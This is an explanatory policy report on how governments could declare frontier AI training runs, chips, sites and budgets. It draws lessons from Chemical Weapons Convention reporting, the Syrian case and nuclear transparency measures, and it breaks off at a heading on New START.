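# What a state could declare to keep its frontier AI development visible

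## What the declaration would promise

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement in which a state lists specified activities, sites, holdings or spending, usually at fixed intervals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention file declarations about their chemical industries every year, and several nuclear-armed states have published figures about their weapons or materials. A government could do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It would promise not to build such systems in secret and back that promise by regularly listing its large training runs, the data centers and chips used for them, the agencies in charge and their spending.

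Any government can declare that it has no secret AI program, and a government that has one has the most reason to make that claim. The list in the declaration matters more than this promise because other states can compare the list with what they already know.

### How developers build frontier AI

An AI model of this kind is a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Its developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. This whole computation is called a training run, as is any later round that substantially improves an existing model. The size of a run is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware.

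The hardware consists of AI chips, which are processors specialized for training or running models. A common unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format widely used for training. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, with a chip twice as fast counting as two. Chips also differ in memory and in the number formats they handle well, so two people counting honestly could reach different totals for the same building. A state that declares its chips would therefore have to publish its conversion rule along with the total.

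A training run of 10^26 FLOP would keep about 29,000 H100 chips busy for 100 days. This assumes that each chip averages 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 40% of its top speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that speed, the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. With their servers, the chips would need nearly 40 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment itself, excluding cooling and other overheads), roughly what 30,000 American homes draw on average. The developer has to house them in a data center with the necessary power lines, cooling and networking. Large training runs therefore leave physical traces, so a declaration of them can, at least in principle, be checked.

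### The program that the pledge would rule out

Companies do most frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described powerful AI as a private-sector undertaking with very little government oversight, unlike nuclear weapons and space exploration, which the state led from the start. Governments might therefore seem to have little to hide.

Companies are visible largely because they need customers and investors, so they release models and announce data centers. A government program could do without that publicity and hide within the private industry around it. A ministry could rent capacity in a commercial data center, or pay a company to train a model that never goes on sale, and the building would look the same from outside. In the United States, the government might not even need companies' consent. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the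 Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defense contracts. By taking up the available computing power this way, the government might in effect end frontier training outside its own project without nationalizing any company. Whether the law goes that far is disputed.

The best-known proposal for a state program came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions of AGI vary; Hastings-Woodhouse uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was enormous, fast and secret, and only the secrecy would conflict with the pledge. A state could spend as much as it liked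 on a race to AGI, provided that it declared the spending. In this respect the pledge is a confidence-building measure, which reduces states' uncertainty about one another's activities without limiting those activities.

Other states have reasons to care about the secrecy in particular. Hastings-Woodhouse lists loss of control over powerful systems among the possible dangers, and the effects of such an accident would reach other countries. She also warns that shifts in the balance of power could set off military escalation, and advises the leaders of a centralized project to plan for sabotage or threats of military action as it nears its goal. Secrecy seems likely to make this worse. A government that cannot see how far a rival has got may assume the worst and speed up its own program, or attack a program that was years from success. Openness also carries a risk, because a rival who learns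 that it is behind may speed up too. The case for declaring assumes that wrong guesses are the greater danger, and nobody has tested that assumption for AI.

### Declaring alone, in exchange, or under inspection

A state that declares unilaterally needs nobody's consent and can start at once, but it chooses its own format, and the next government can drop the practice just as quickly. In an exchange of declarations, two or more states fill in the same form on the same date. Each receives the others' declarations in return for its own and can stop if another does, but none has the right to enter another's buildings. A treaty with inspection adds that right and a legal duty to declare, but it takes a long time to negotiate.

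European security arrangements went through a similar sequence during the Cold War. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces it from 1975, when 35 states agreed in Helsinki to a voluntary exchange of information about major military activities. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification provisions. By the Vienna Document of 1990, the participating states had accepted annual exchanges of military information and on-site inspections. So a modest voluntary measure can grow into an inspected one within fifteen years, though the Cold War was ending at the same time, which surely helped.

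Governments disagree about whether the voluntary step helps or gets in the way. Puscas reports that in UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding instrument. Pakistan held that such measures are meaningful in the context of binding rules. The United Kingdom replied, in effect, that a treaty would not be enough by itself either, since states would need confidence-building measures to put it into practice. Puscas also argues that states have to develop the procedures behind these measures jointly if the measures are to create trust, which is a serious difficulty for any state acting alone. Such a state could partly address this by publishing its declaration format in advance and inviting others to use it.

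### Five choices for every item

Whatever the form, the drafters face the same five choices for each item in the declaration.

Governments must first settle what to list, and the terms can be hard to define. For example, it may be unclear whether an agency that takes a finished commercial model and trains it further for its own purposes has begun a new training run. Governments have faced this problem before with cyber operations. In 2013, the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe worried that they would misunderstand one another about such operations, so they agreed, as a voluntary step, to share lists of their national terminology.

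The declaration would also need a reporting threshold, the size above which a run, site, holding or expense must be listed. The United States briefly had one for training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government of plans to train models using more than 10^26 FLOP, and to disclose the results of certain safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies sent those reports only to their own government, but a state needs similar reports because it cannot declare private training runs that it does not know about. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better training methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. A dangerous model can then fall below a threshold that once covered every model of its class.

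The third choice is timing. Annual declarations are easy to administer, but the 100-day run in the example above could begin and end between two of them. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about reports inside a government project, recommends reporting on a regular schedule, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) rises by a set amount or any capability on an agreed list appears. AI companies were already using compute triggers in 2025. By her account, OpenAI tested its models again at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A state could adapt this idea by declaring a very large run when it starts.

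The state would also have to choose who sees the declaration. It might publish everything, or send it only to other governments, to a single rival or to an international secretariat. Publication lets journalists and independent researchers examine the declaration, and they may notice what diplomats overlook, but it also shows saboteurs where the facilities are. One compromise is to declare a quantity as a range, or "banded figure", such as 20,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents.

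Finally, exemptions belong in the scope clause, which specifies the activities and bodies the declaration covers, including military and classified ones. Military and civilian AI use much the same chips and are hard to separate, so an exemption for defense work could leave the declaration covering almost nothing.

An invented entry shows how the choices fit together: "By 31 March each year the government will publish every training run above 10^26 FLOP that any public body, or any contractor working for one, carried out in the previous calendar year." Adding "civilian" before "public body" would leave the promise sounding generous but exclude the defense ministry and the intelligence services, which are the most likely to run a secret program.

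### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can fail by being incorrect, meaning that something the state declared is false, or incomplete, meaning that the state left out something it should have declared. Nuclear inspectors also use the terms "correctness" and "completeness".

Suppose a state declares three data centers with 20,000 H100-equivalents in each. Inspectors visit all three, count the chips and find the declared amount at each, so the declaration is correct. It is still badly incomplete if there is a fourth data center in a disused mine, and the three visits would not have revealed it. To check completeness, someone has to search for undeclared sites without knowing in advance where they are.

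The promise not to build frontier AI in secret is entirely a claim that the declaration is complete, which is much harder to establish than that its entries are accurate. Accurate entries help only indirectly, by limiting what could be hidden. For example, if a state truthfully declares that certain chips are in one building, those chips are not running a secret project in another.

### What governments have agreed so far

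Governments produced an unusual amount of AI diplomacy in the autumn of 2026. Hardly any of it concerns information of this kind.

The broadest text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September and signed by leaders and ministers from Norway, Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and other countries, and by the president of the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last request is the most relevant to declarations, because such an institution would need statements to verify, but the signatories did not specify any. Stanciuc (2026) pointed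 out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the list stood at 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September, without the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Secret programs in the United States and China would worry other countries most.

Britain, France and Japan did sign the next text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. So did Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It is a declaration only in the diplomatic sense, a statement of shared intentions. Its firmest promise about information is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of model evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository for them. On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the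 value" of agreeing on how to classify them, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Of the five choices, the Paris text partly settles what to publish and to whom. It sets no threshold or interval, and the word "non-sensitive" creates an exemption of unknown size. It does not cover sites, chips or budgets. Evaluators can test only the models they are given, so their published findings could not reveal a program they had never heard of. The clause on employee concerns might, with luck, reveal one. In it, the policy makers among the signatories committed to secure channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks, and employees are often outsiders' first source on a hidden project. But the clause does not mention undeclared state programs, and someone with a security clearance would want it to cover them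 explicitly.

The United States and China have proceeded separately. At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House named the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

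The incident channel has the same gaps as the Paris text, and they may matter more in a crisis. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House left "incident" undefined, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) finds it unclear what notifications each side would give the other. EconoTimes cites a warning from the writer Christopher LaRoche that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The channel also would not reveal a secret program that runs smoothly, because an alert is sent only after something has gone wrong.

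Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That makes an international inspectorate unlikely, at least under this administration, but it does not obviously exclude a declaration that the United States makes by itself, or a limited exchange with Beijing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thought that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hold back even this.

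Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and to allow no autonomous AI in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In the report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for closer communication on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding restricts only how the two militaries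 use AI, so either country could comply fully and still build its most advanced systems in secret.

Neither account mentions a declaration of training runs, sites, chips or budgets. No other state appears to have made one by the end of November 2026, though a confidential exchange between two governments would not appear in public records.

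## Chemical Weapons Convention declarations as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges its 193 member states to report on parts of their civilian chemical industries. Private companies own most of the plants, and many of the chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both printing inks and mustard gas. Member states have been submitting these reports for almost thirty years, and a government drafting an AI declaration would face a similar mixture of private ownership, dual use and trade secrets.

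### From the factory to The Hague

Every member state has a National Authority, an office that collects figures from companies under national law. It passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, process the declarations and inspect plants. Companies do not report directly to the OPCW. In Britain, companies fill in electronic forms by a deadline set in a legal notice, and the government compiles national totals from the forms, according to its guidance *Chemical Weapons Convention*. India's National Authority (NACWC) must forward companies' declarations by 31 March, according to its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*.

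A new member must file an initial declaration within 30 days, listing any chemical weapons, any facility that has made them since 1 January 1946, and the relevant civilian plants. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), revised in 2022, includes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the state has taken part in a transfer of chemical weapons since 1946. A state that answers no to every question can file the checklist as its whole declaration. An untrue "no" is a specific false statement, which is harder to excuse as an oversight than an omitted item.

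### Lighter reporting for lower risks

The Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. The criteria in the US regulations are toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility (vLex, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*). Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains mostly precursors that industry makes in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains mostly chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A fourth category covers plants that produce large quantities of other organic chemicals.

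| Category | Examples | A site must report above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical use; any amount for protective use | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2 | Amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
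| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one compound containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The ban applies most directly to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It must make most of them at a single small facility. Only laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year, none of it for protective purposes, are exempt from reporting.

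The thresholds rise down the table because the chemicals lower down have more peaceful producers. Hardly anyone has a peaceful reason to make a kilogram of sarin, so a report of that much is highly informative. Phosgene killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but the plastics industry now uses enormous amounts of it, and a one-kilogram threshold would overwhelm the Secretariat with reports about ordinary factories. States also need not report dilute mixtures, and the cut-off for thiodiglycol and the Schedule 3 chemicals is a concentration of 30%.

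The fourth category differs from the others because its chemicals may be harmless. States list these plants because of what their versatile equipment could make, whatever they are making now. The US regulations describe the purpose as identifying facilities "capable of producing chemical warfare agents or precursors". Sites that produce only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt.

*Thresholds*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), describes the inspection thresholds as generally ten times the reporting thresholds. The factor is ten for Schedule 2 but about seven for Schedule 3, and many of the other organic plants become open to inspection at the same 200 tonnes that makes them reportable. Where the inspection threshold is higher, the OPCW knows about smaller sites that it does not routinely visit.

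### The yearly cycle

Members report on each calendar year twice. For Schedules 2 and 3, a forecast is due 60 days before the year begins, and a report of actual activities is due within 90 days of its end. Forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities are due 90 days before the year begins. Owners of other organic plants make no forecast, and the state only updates its list of these plants once a year.

Suppose a factory makes thiodiglycol in June 2027. The state should have forecast this by early November 2026, and it should report the actual quantity by the end of March 2028. If the company doesn't decide to make the batch until April 2027, the state must declare the change at least five days before production begins. Companies need this flexibility because forecasting a year's activity may be "extremely difficult" for them, as the UK government (2025) concedes in its guidance on Schedule 3.

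The rules for starting and stopping are just as specific. A state that plans a new small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals has to declare it 180 days before operations begin. A Schedule 2 site stays on the list if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, so an operator cannot remove it by pausing for a year. The OPCW handbook lists common mistakes by states, including late notices of additional plans and missing "nil declarations", which explain why a previously listed plant has dropped below the threshold. In 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, had to remind members to file on time and asked those expecting difficulties to warn the Secretariat.

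### One plant's entry

States declare Schedule 2 sites in more detail than any other ordinary civilian plants. Part VII of the treaty's Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*) sets out what they must declare and what the Secretariat passes on to other member states that ask. The invented entry below follows the main fields in Part VII.

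| Field | Invented entry | Passed on to other states? |
|---|---|---|
| Site and operator | Northfield Works, Northfield Chemicals | Yes |
| Address | 14 Dock Road, Northfield | Yes |
| Plant's main activity | Solvents for inks and dyes | Yes |
| Chemical | Thiodiglycol, produced and stored | Yes |
| Building | No. 7 | No |
| Type of plant | Multi-purpose | No |
| Production capacity | 900 tonnes a year | No |
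| Produced last year | 412 tonnes | No |
| Planned for next year | 450 tonnes, February to May | No |
| Purpose | Sale to domestic ink makers; export to two named countries | No |

A rival government can therefore learn that the plant exists, where it is and which chemical it handles. Only the Secretariat learns how much the plant makes, and it receives the exact figure.

Even the Secretariat receives less detail about the lower tiers. A Schedule 3 site reports its production of each chemical in one of five bands: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000. Most other organic plants report in one of three bands: below 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or above 10,000. A Schedule 3 plant could therefore raise its phosgene output from 11,000 to 90,000 tonnes and still report the same band. Negotiators could tolerate this because the exact tonnage of a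 bulk chemical reveals little about weapons, though it is very useful to a competitor.

States also declare national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, including imports and exports. For Schedule 2, they break down this trade by partner country. Both partners report the same shipments, so the Secretariat can compare their figures, and an annex to the handbook explains how states should resolve discrepancies. An honest trading partner can therefore expose a false declaration without anyone visiting a plant.

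### Protecting trade secrets

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs how the organization in The Hague handles the figures. The state marks how sensitive its information is, and the declaration forms have a column for this beside the individual fields. It sends confidential declarations with an official representative or through an encrypted system. The Secretariat gives its employees only the information they need for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and they must store plant data in a form that does not directly identify the facility. A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between states and the organization over breaches.

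In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general said that the policy has to let states demonstrate compliance while protecting sensitive information. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can show its production records to an OPCW inspector with little risk if it trusts the inspector to keep them from its competitors.

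### Inspections, questions and challenges

A routine inspection is essentially meant to confirm that a plant's declaration is accurate, according to the UK government (2016). Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and stay for up to 96 hours. They can examine production records, pipework, storage and waste, and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. The Secretariat must choose sites so that nobody can predict exactly when it will visit, but it may inspect each site no more than twice a year.

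The rules are less strict for Schedule 3 and other organic plants, where operators get 120 hours' notice and inspections last up to 24 hours. The treaty also caps these inspections at three per country each year plus 5% of the country's declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year and a country with 1,000 at most 20, so the largest industries have the smallest share of their sites inspected. In 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections worldwide, when members had declared roughly 5,000 sites.

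All of this mainly tests whether what a state declared is correct. Samples can reveal undeclared activity inside a declared plant, but a routine inspection cannot reach a plant the state left off its declaration. The Convention relies on member states to catch such omissions. Any member can ask another to explain a suspicious matter, directly or through the Executive Council, and the other has ten days to reply.

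A state that remains suspicious can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse. Three-quarters of the Executive Council's members can stop the inspection, but only within 12 hours and only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope. The accused government can propose a different perimeter and shroud sensitive equipment. It must let inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, which is enough time to move small items but not to dismantle a factory.

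In principle, challenge inspections are the convention's strongest check on whether declarations are complete, but no state appears ever to have requested one. A state that does so publicly accuses another, must know where to send the inspectors, and risks embarrassment if they find nothing. The power to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but there is no good way to measure how much.

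### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta. In October it filed an initial declaration that included about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Much of what it declared was real. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 were destroyed, as were all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

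The declaration was also badly incomplete. From 2014 a special team in the Secretariat identified gaps and contradictions in it. The government had responded with 20 amendments by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). In April 2017 the government used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

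So for about a decade the inspectors knew the declaration was wrong but could not find what was missing. That changed only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, its UN representative said in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, Hammoud (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. Inspectors confirmed in August that 42 empty aerial bombs had been destroyed.

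The search continues. Of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised since 2014, 19 were still open in May 2026, before the latest amendment. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. Its teams had visited over 20 locations by then and thought that at least four might need declaring. They presumably began with the most suspicious, so little can be inferred about the rest from that proportion. Some evidence is also missing. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

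Syria's list may never be complete, even with a cooperative government. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he does not expect "a 100-percent accurate declaration". Israeli airstrikes on former weapons sites have complicated the search, and the OPCW withdrew its staff for several weeks in spring 2026 because of the war in the region.

At the Security Council in September, Russia's delegate accused the Secretariat of politicizing the case and dragging it out for more than ten years, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). That accusation is hard to defend because the munitions found in May justified the Secretariat's doubts about the declaration.

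*OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure the Council demanded first. By late May it had completed none of them, but the members had agreed in November 2025 that the Council could take partial progress into account. This was probably wise, because a government that inherits a false declaration needs some reward for correcting it. It also meant restoring Syria's rights without knowing whether its declaration was complete.

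### What an AI declaration could borrow

The convention's reporting chain would be the easiest part to adapt to AI. A national office could collect figures from AI companies and data-center operators under domestic law, combine them with figures from public agencies and file one declaration for the country. AI declarations would share the convention's weakness, however. Because all the information passes through the state, the system works well against a company that hides activity from its government but badly against a government that hides its own, as Assad's did in Syria.

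A state could also apply the Convention's tiers to AI, giving full details of its largest training runs and much less about data centers that have enough chips for such a run but currently serve ordinary customers. Those data centers resemble the versatile organic plants of the fourth category, which states declare because of what they could be used to make. The Convention's timing rules would help with training runs short enough to fall between two annual reports. The state would disclose these runs before they started, either in a forecast or, for unplanned runs, in a notice five days ahead. Developers often change their plans, so the notices would probably be more useful than the forecast.

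Using bands in AI declarations would need more care. The Convention's members give exact figures for the more dangerous chemicals and bands for the bulk ones. A government worried about its AI secrets would be tempted to do the reverse, using bands for its largest holdings, which are the ones other states most want to know about. The Convention's members give exact figures to a secretariat and withhold them from rivals. AI has no such secretariat, so a state declaring alone would have to choose between publishing a sensitive number and publishing a vague one.

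Other parts of the model depend on the ban on chemical weapons. An inspector who finds a large batch of sarin in a fertilizer plant has found a violation, whatever the plant declared. A large training run would break the pledge only if it were missing from the declaration, so an inspector could not identify a violation from the run alone. The ban also makes states more willing to admit inspectors, since they have renounced the weapons and, if they are honest, have little military advantage to protect. States that declare frontier AI would intend to keep using it, often in competition with the governments reading the declaration, and would press harder for exemptions.

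The chemical lists are also unusually stable. Members first amended them in 2019, 22 years after the Convention took effect, by adding three families of chemicals and one compound to Schedule 1. Thresholds for training runs go out of date much faster, so an AI declaration would need a quick way to revise them.

The Convention also has standing inspectors who can test physical samples. In 2025 and 2026, OPCW teams sampled deteriorated barrels buried in Syria, and laboratories identified two chemical warfare agents in the samples. A chip used to train a secret model carries no comparable residue. Inspectors of AI development would depend much more on computer logs and electricity records, which the operator keeps and could falsify. No international body yet employs people to examine such records.

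## Nuclear transparency measures as models

Unlike the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons, but they still give rivals some information about them. The measures they have used range from a single published total to a database of individual missiles. Two of these measures run through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civil nuclear programs through inspections and accounting checks known as safeguards.

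| Measure | What a state reports | Who receives it | Precision | Outside check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium guidelines | Civil plutonium at the end of each year | IAEA, which publishes it | 100 kg, often finer | Safeguards on less than half the material | Eight of nine states report |
| Additional Protocol | Buildings, equipment, research, ten-year plans | IAEA, in confidence | Mostly general descriptions | Visits at 24 hours' notice or less | In force in more than 140 states |
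| New START | Every long-range missile, launcher and bomber, plus warhead totals | The other party | Exact | Up to 18 inspections a year, and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space-launch policies, past launches, notice of new ones | Other members | Class of missile, time window, area, direction | None, though some members can detect launches | Operating without China |
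| US stockpile releases | Total warheads | The public | Exact | None | Irregular |
| UK stockpile statements | Maximum number of warheads | The public | A ceiling | None | Reduced in 2021 |

### One form for nine plutonium owners

Nuclear reactors produce plutonium as they run. Once a reprocessing plant has separated it from the spent fuel, the owner can put it into new fuel or into a bomb. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* contains notes that Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States sent the agency in late 1997 about their policies for managing this material. The arrangement, called INFCIRC/549 after the document's number, is voluntary. Each year the participants fill in the same short form, stating how much separated civil plutonium they hold at reprocessing plants, fuel factories,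 reactors and elsewhere, how much of it belongs to foreign owners, and how much of their own is abroad.

The entries on ownership make it possible to check one country's declaration against another's. Japan declared 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, of which 8.6 tonnes were in Japan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). A separate Japanese report puts 21.7 tonnes of the remainder in Britain and 14.1 in France. These figures fit within the foreign plutonium that the two countries declared, which was 24.1 tonnes in Britain and 14.45 in France. To hide five tonnes by claiming they were in France, Japan would need France to make a false declaration too. AI companies often rent computing capacity abroad, so the company's home government and the host government could check each other's declarations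 in the same way.

States round their entries to the nearest 100 kilograms and may describe small amounts as less than 50. Belgium's latest entry is "not zero, but less than 50 kg". The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a holding described this way could be enough for six. This matters little for Belgium, whose material is under safeguards. But whoever sets the bands for an AI declaration should make the lowest one narrower than the smallest holding that would worry another state.

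A larger weakness is that each state decides which of its plutonium is civil. The United States declared 49.4 tonnes, most of which analysts believe is still in the form of weapon components. It chose to include this material because it no longer wants it for weapons. A less forthcoming government could leave material out of its declaration by calling it military. Other owners never joined, including India, which has an estimated 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). International safeguards cover only about 146 of the 379 tonnes that participants declare. For the rest, other states have to rely on the owners' figures and on their various undertakings not to use the material for military purposes.

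China has stopped reporting its plutonium holdings. Its last form showed 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016, and by March 2026 it had filed nothing for any of the following eight years. Meanwhile it was building reprocessing plants and reactors suited to producing more plutonium, so the missing figures are the ones other governments would most like to see. The United States also skipped its report for 2023, but it returned the next year and supplied some of the missing numbers. Outsiders noticed both gaps because the forms are due every year. A fixed date for AI declarations would make a missed one just as noticeable, although outsiders could not tell from the gap alone whether the government was hiding a program or had lost interest.

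### Declaring what surrounds the material

A state's declaration of its plutonium cannot reveal a weapons program that has not yet made any. Inspectors learned this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and inspectors had regularly visited the declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research center while weapons work went on in others at the same site. The IAEA concluded from Iraq, and from later events in North Korea, that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement.

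Article 2 of the protocol lists what the state must declare. The right-hand column below illustrates how a government might adapt the main items to AI.

| Item in Article 2 | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Each building on a nuclear site, with its use and a map | Each building on a data-center campus, with its use and a map |
| Scale of work at places that make listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts | Output of factories that make AI chips and servers |
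| Exports of listed equipment | Exports of AI chips |
| Fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material | Research on training methods that involves no large training run |
| Plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Planned data centers and government AI programs |

The state files its first declaration within 180 days and updates most of it every May. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives governments a standard layout. Myanmar's atomic energy agency (DAE Myanmar, 2018) turned the declaration's items into yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" leads to a further form.

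The item on research is the most unusual because it covers work that involves no nuclear material. A laboratory that tests empty centrifuge rotors has no uranium for an inspector to weigh, but it may have made substantial progress toward enriching some. If the government funds, authorizes or controls such research, the state must say where it takes place and describe it in general terms. For research outside government control, the state need only "make every reasonable effort" to provide the information, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). This compromise is tolerable in nuclear technology because governments pay for most of the sensitive work. In AI, companies do most of that work, so copying the clause word for word would leave most of it under the weaker duty.

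The agency compares the declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. It can ask to visit a location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. Preparing a declaration can also reveal undisclosed past work, because officials have to ask every laboratory what it does. In August 2004, while South Korea was preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it told the agency that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier, though only about 0.2 grams. The government said it had not known of the experiment.

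The nuclear-armed states agreed to declare much less. The UK's protocol (UK government, 2018) requires it to declare research only if the work is done for, with or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. The American version lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. These exclusions make some sense in a system meant to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, but in an AI declaration they would exempt the programs that other governments fear.

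### New START's running account

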